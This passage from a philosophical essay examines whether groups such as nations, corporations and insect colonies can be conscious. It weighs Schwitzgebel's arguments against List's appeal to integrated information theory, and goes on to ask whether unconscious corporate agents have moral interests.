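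To support the fourth premise, Schwitzgebel imagines "supersquids" whose brains are spread over a thousand tentacles linked by light signals. They can send detached tentacles hunting far across the sea without interrupting their thoughts. He also imagines "antheads", which look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects in their heads instead of neurons. The antheads love Shakespeare's plays, even though none of the insects has heard of him. Denying that these creatures are conscious because there are gaps between their parts would seem to be mere prejudice.

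The sixth premise rests partly on arithmetic. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye. If other people's actions account for one part in 300 of what those cells pick up, the number of links between people is

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

Schwitzgebel concedes that a huge download would not be conscious, so the amount of information alone is not enough for consciousness. He adds that the country uses its information to pursue goals and keep track of itself. For example, its army goes around mountains, its census counts its people, and its diplomats announce its position on Iran.

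Some philosophers rule out conscious wholes with conscious parts. Hilary Putnam did so in 1965 to avoid treating "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers", but gave no further argument. Ned Block objected that, under Putnam's rule, you would lose consciousness if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even though you would go on talking about your experiences as before. Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) defends a narrower rule, which excludes a group only if its conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that this rule may not exclude actual groups, makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and seems ad hoc.

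David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, another objection to the idea that the country is conscious: its intelligence may come mostly from the people in it and only slightly from how they are connected. By this reasoning, an anthead run by two little people talking in its hump would not be a good candidate for a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one part of its brain, which then passes the result to the rest.

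A weaker point in the argument is the step from aliens to the United States. We would have reason to think the supersquids are conscious because they describe their dreams to us, and we have reason to think rabbits are conscious because their brains are much like ours. We have neither kind of evidence for the United States, whose spokespeople report its policies but never what it is like to be the country. Schwitzgebel could answer that any theory broad enough to cover both squids and rabbits will also cover the United States, but whether it does depends on the theory.

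### Integrated information

List applies integrated information theory, which seems to give the opposite result. According to this theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. Tononi calls this degree of dependence Φ (phi). Many systems have a little Φ, so even a very simple device could have a tiny amount of experience.

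List uses a simplified version for a system of on/off switches, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Divide the switches into two parts, A and B. Keep A as it is, set B at random, and ask how uncertain A's next state becomes:

EI(B→A) = H(*Y*<sub>A</sub> | *X*<sub>A</sub>).

*X*<sub>A</sub> is the present state of A, *Y*<sub>A</sub> is its next state, and H measures uncertainty in bits. A coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The total is the sum of this calculation and the same calculation in the other direction. Φ is the total for the division where the two parts depend on each other least, after adjusting for their size.

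If two switches copy each other at every step, setting one at random makes the other equally likely to be on or off at the next step. Each direction therefore contributes 1 bit, and Φ is 2. Two such pairs with no link between them each have a Φ of 2, but the four switches together have a Φ of 0, because separating the pairs cuts no connections.

The two pairs can then be weakly linked in both directions, so that whenever both switches in one pair are on, the first switch in the other pair does the opposite of what it otherwise would. Two random switches are both on a quarter of the time, so the link adds about 0.8 bits of uncertainty each way. The four switches together now have a Φ of about 1.6, still below the Φ of 2 that each pair has.

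The theory also includes an exclusion postulate, which says that where one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. In the example, each pair would have a little experience and the foursome would have none, although its Φ is well above zero. List thinks people in an organisation are like the pairs. The parts of each person's brain depend on one another far more than colleagues do, so the members are conscious and the organisation is not. The same reasoning would rule out consciousness in the swarm if a bee's brain is more tightly integrated than the cluster of bees on the branch.

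List also argues that groups have little conscious experience even without the exclusion postulate. Companies consist of departments that mostly run themselves, and if half the board voted at random, the other half would still behave sensibly. Much of the thinking happens inside individual heads, as Chalmers suggested. List's argument is a good answer to Schwitzgebel's arithmetic, which measures how much information passes between people rather than how much their next states depend on it. But nobody has calculated Φ for a company or a brain, so List's comparison of the two is an informed guess.

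Schwitzgebel draws an odd consequence from the exclusion postulate. He imagines an election with so many ballot questions that the country's Φ rises to just below that of a voter's brain. One more postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness at once, without changing what any of them said or did. He also finds it strange that Tononi accepts that a single light detector has experience but treats it as absurd that two people talking could have experience as a pair.

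### How the theory stands

Some clinical evidence supports integrated information theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute little or nothing to consciousness, and the theory can explain this by how differently its neurons are connected. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of an awake person, it triggers a complex pattern of activity across many areas. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes simple and uniform. List reports that a measure based on these responses separates conscious from unconscious people well. Other theories that link consciousness to widespread communication in the brain could probably explain this too.

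In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test in *Nature* that supporters of rival theories of consciousness had helped to design. The consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay in synchrony for as long as the image was visible. Those areas carried information about the image throughout, but they did not stay in synchrony.

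The main rival, global workspace theory, did no better. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Its supporters expected a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find one.

In a 2023 open letter, 124 researchers had already called integrated information theory pseudoscience. In 2025, some critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the theory's core claims cannot be tested, and its supporters replied in the same journal. The experiment does not settle that dispute. It tested predictions about where and when the brain is active, but it did not measure Φ or test the exclusion postulate. List's case against conscious groups depends on those parts of the theory.

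Aaronson described a number-crunching system with an enormous Φ that nobody would think conscious, which suggests that a high Φ is not sufficient for consciousness. This is less damaging to List's argument, which requires only that a high Φ be necessary. If that claim is also wrong, his argument fails, and global workspace theory would be much more favorable to group consciousness, since a newsroom in which any reporter's discovery quickly reaches every desk has something like a workspace. List objects that this theory explains why information is widely available but only assumes that available information is experienced.

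### Awareness without a point of view

In Block's terms, the newsroom clearly has access consciousness but may lack phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. List thinks groups can literally be aware of things. The FBI, for example, is aware of a fact if it holds an explicit belief about it that the right people can retrieve and act on. An organisation can also attend to a scandal and neglect something else. List's university has a kind of sleep, when its offices close and its email servers send automatic replies, and an emergency can wake it. None of this requires the group to have subjective experience.

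The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues that this kind of awareness is all the consciousness that intentional agency requires. If she is right, a company can be an agent without any experience of its own.

Pettit also accepts a form of group consciousness in his 2018 article "Consciousness Incorporated". In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel reports that Pettit wants this form to interest philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious", and finds it unclear whether Pettit means that groups have experiences. If Pettit means only that a group can keep track of its commitments, he and List hardly disagree.

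Stapleton and Froese grant that an ant colony has agency but doubt that it has a point of view. In their view, a point of view requires a specialised subsystem that monitors and regulates what happens inside the agent. People experience this subsystem's activity as emotion, or as things feeling good or bad. In animals, it consists of nerves running throughout the body, and they think it would be hard to build an equivalent out of social interaction alone.

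Stapleton and Froese illustrate the difference between sharing a perspective and forming a single subject with an experiment. Two people in separate places each moved a marker along an invisible line and felt a touch when it met the other person's marker, a fixed object, or a copy that repeated the other person's movements but did not respond. In each of 15 trials, participants had to click when they thought they had found the other person. Trials in which both succeeded were more common than trials in which only one did, and the two often clicked within a few seconds of each other. They had the clearest sense of the other's presence when both had clicked correctly. Stapleton and Froese conclude that the pair shared a perspective, in that each was aware of the other, but that each kept her own point of view and no third subject came into being.

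That seems right about two people, but a colony is a harder case because it regulates its internal condition, as when bees warm or cool the brood. Stapleton and Froese can answer that those bees are not a subsystem that monitors the colony as a whole. But they say only that such a system would be difficult to achieve without physical integration. Schwitzgebel's supersquid example suggests it would be possible if the signals between the parts were fast and rich enough.

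### What people say about groups

Putnam and Tononi both relied on the intuition that group experience is absurd. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested how widely people share it by asking them which sentences about a company sounded natural. People readily accepted that Acme Corporation wants to change its image or intends to release a product, but not that it is experiencing great joy or vividly imagining a purple square. Mind Hacks' *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008) describes similar findings about robots, to which people would ascribe beliefs more readily than feelings. Their judgments about robots seemed to depend on how human the body looked, not on what machinery did the thinking. If that is also true of groups, a company's lack of a face might explain the results better than any view about what consciousness requires.

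The wording may also have mattered. People found it more natural to say that Acme was "upset about the court's recent ruling" than that it was "feeling upset". Knobe and Prinz attributed the difference to the word "feeling", but the first phrase also mentions what Acme is upset about. Adam Arico argued in 2010 that such context affects people's answers.

In the same year, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that students in Hong Kong were more willing than students in the United States to ascribe feelings to groups. They concluded that the intuition against group experience is partly cultural. The finding weakens arguments that assume group experience is obviously absurd. However, two groups of students can't represent two cultures, and their answers don't show whether companies feel anything.

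### Interests without feelings

In 2010 the US Supreme Court decided in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that the government could not restrict companies' independent spending on political campaigns. In 2011 List and Pettit argued that companies should be held responsible for what they do but should not have the same rights as people. Critics asked how List and Pettit could justify this difference, since they define agency the same way for companies and people.

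List's answer is that only an agent capable of experience matters morally in its own right. A company may still need rights, such as the right to make contracts, but only because they benefit people. If letting companies speak freely in elections harms people more than it helps them, companies have no claim to that freedom. On this view, a company that feels nothing can have goals, but no one need be concerned for its sake when people frustrate them.

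The opposing view is that agency can be enough for having interests, even without consciousness. Some philosophers think a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels the benefit. Someone who wants her novel to survive her may have an interest in its survival, even though she won't be there to enjoy it. If getting what one wants is what counts, a company with settled aims may have interests too. Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that a being with preferences and plans could matter morally even if it felt nothing.

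Kant's ethics may lead in the same direction, because it bases a person's worth on rational agency rather than the capacity for pleasure. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) argues that companies can be moral agents in Kant's sense without consciousness, and can even treat their own "humanity" as an end in itself. The argument is about what companies owe to others, but a Kantian who accepts it needs a further reason to deny that others owe companies respect.

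Suppose a mutual insurance society has pursued growth for a century. Its members find better cover elsewhere, its staff are happy to retire, and a vote to wind it up harms no individual, but the society's main goal has failed for good. List would say that there is nothing to regret. Someone who thinks that agency alone grounds interests has to say that there is a loss, even if a small one that the members' interests may outweigh.

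List's answer seems right about the society. It is harder to accept for a human being who made plans, kept promises and worked for years on a garden but had never felt anything. Most people would hesitate to trample her garden, perhaps because her plans matter, or perhaps because they cannot imagine her gardening without also imagining that she enjoys it.
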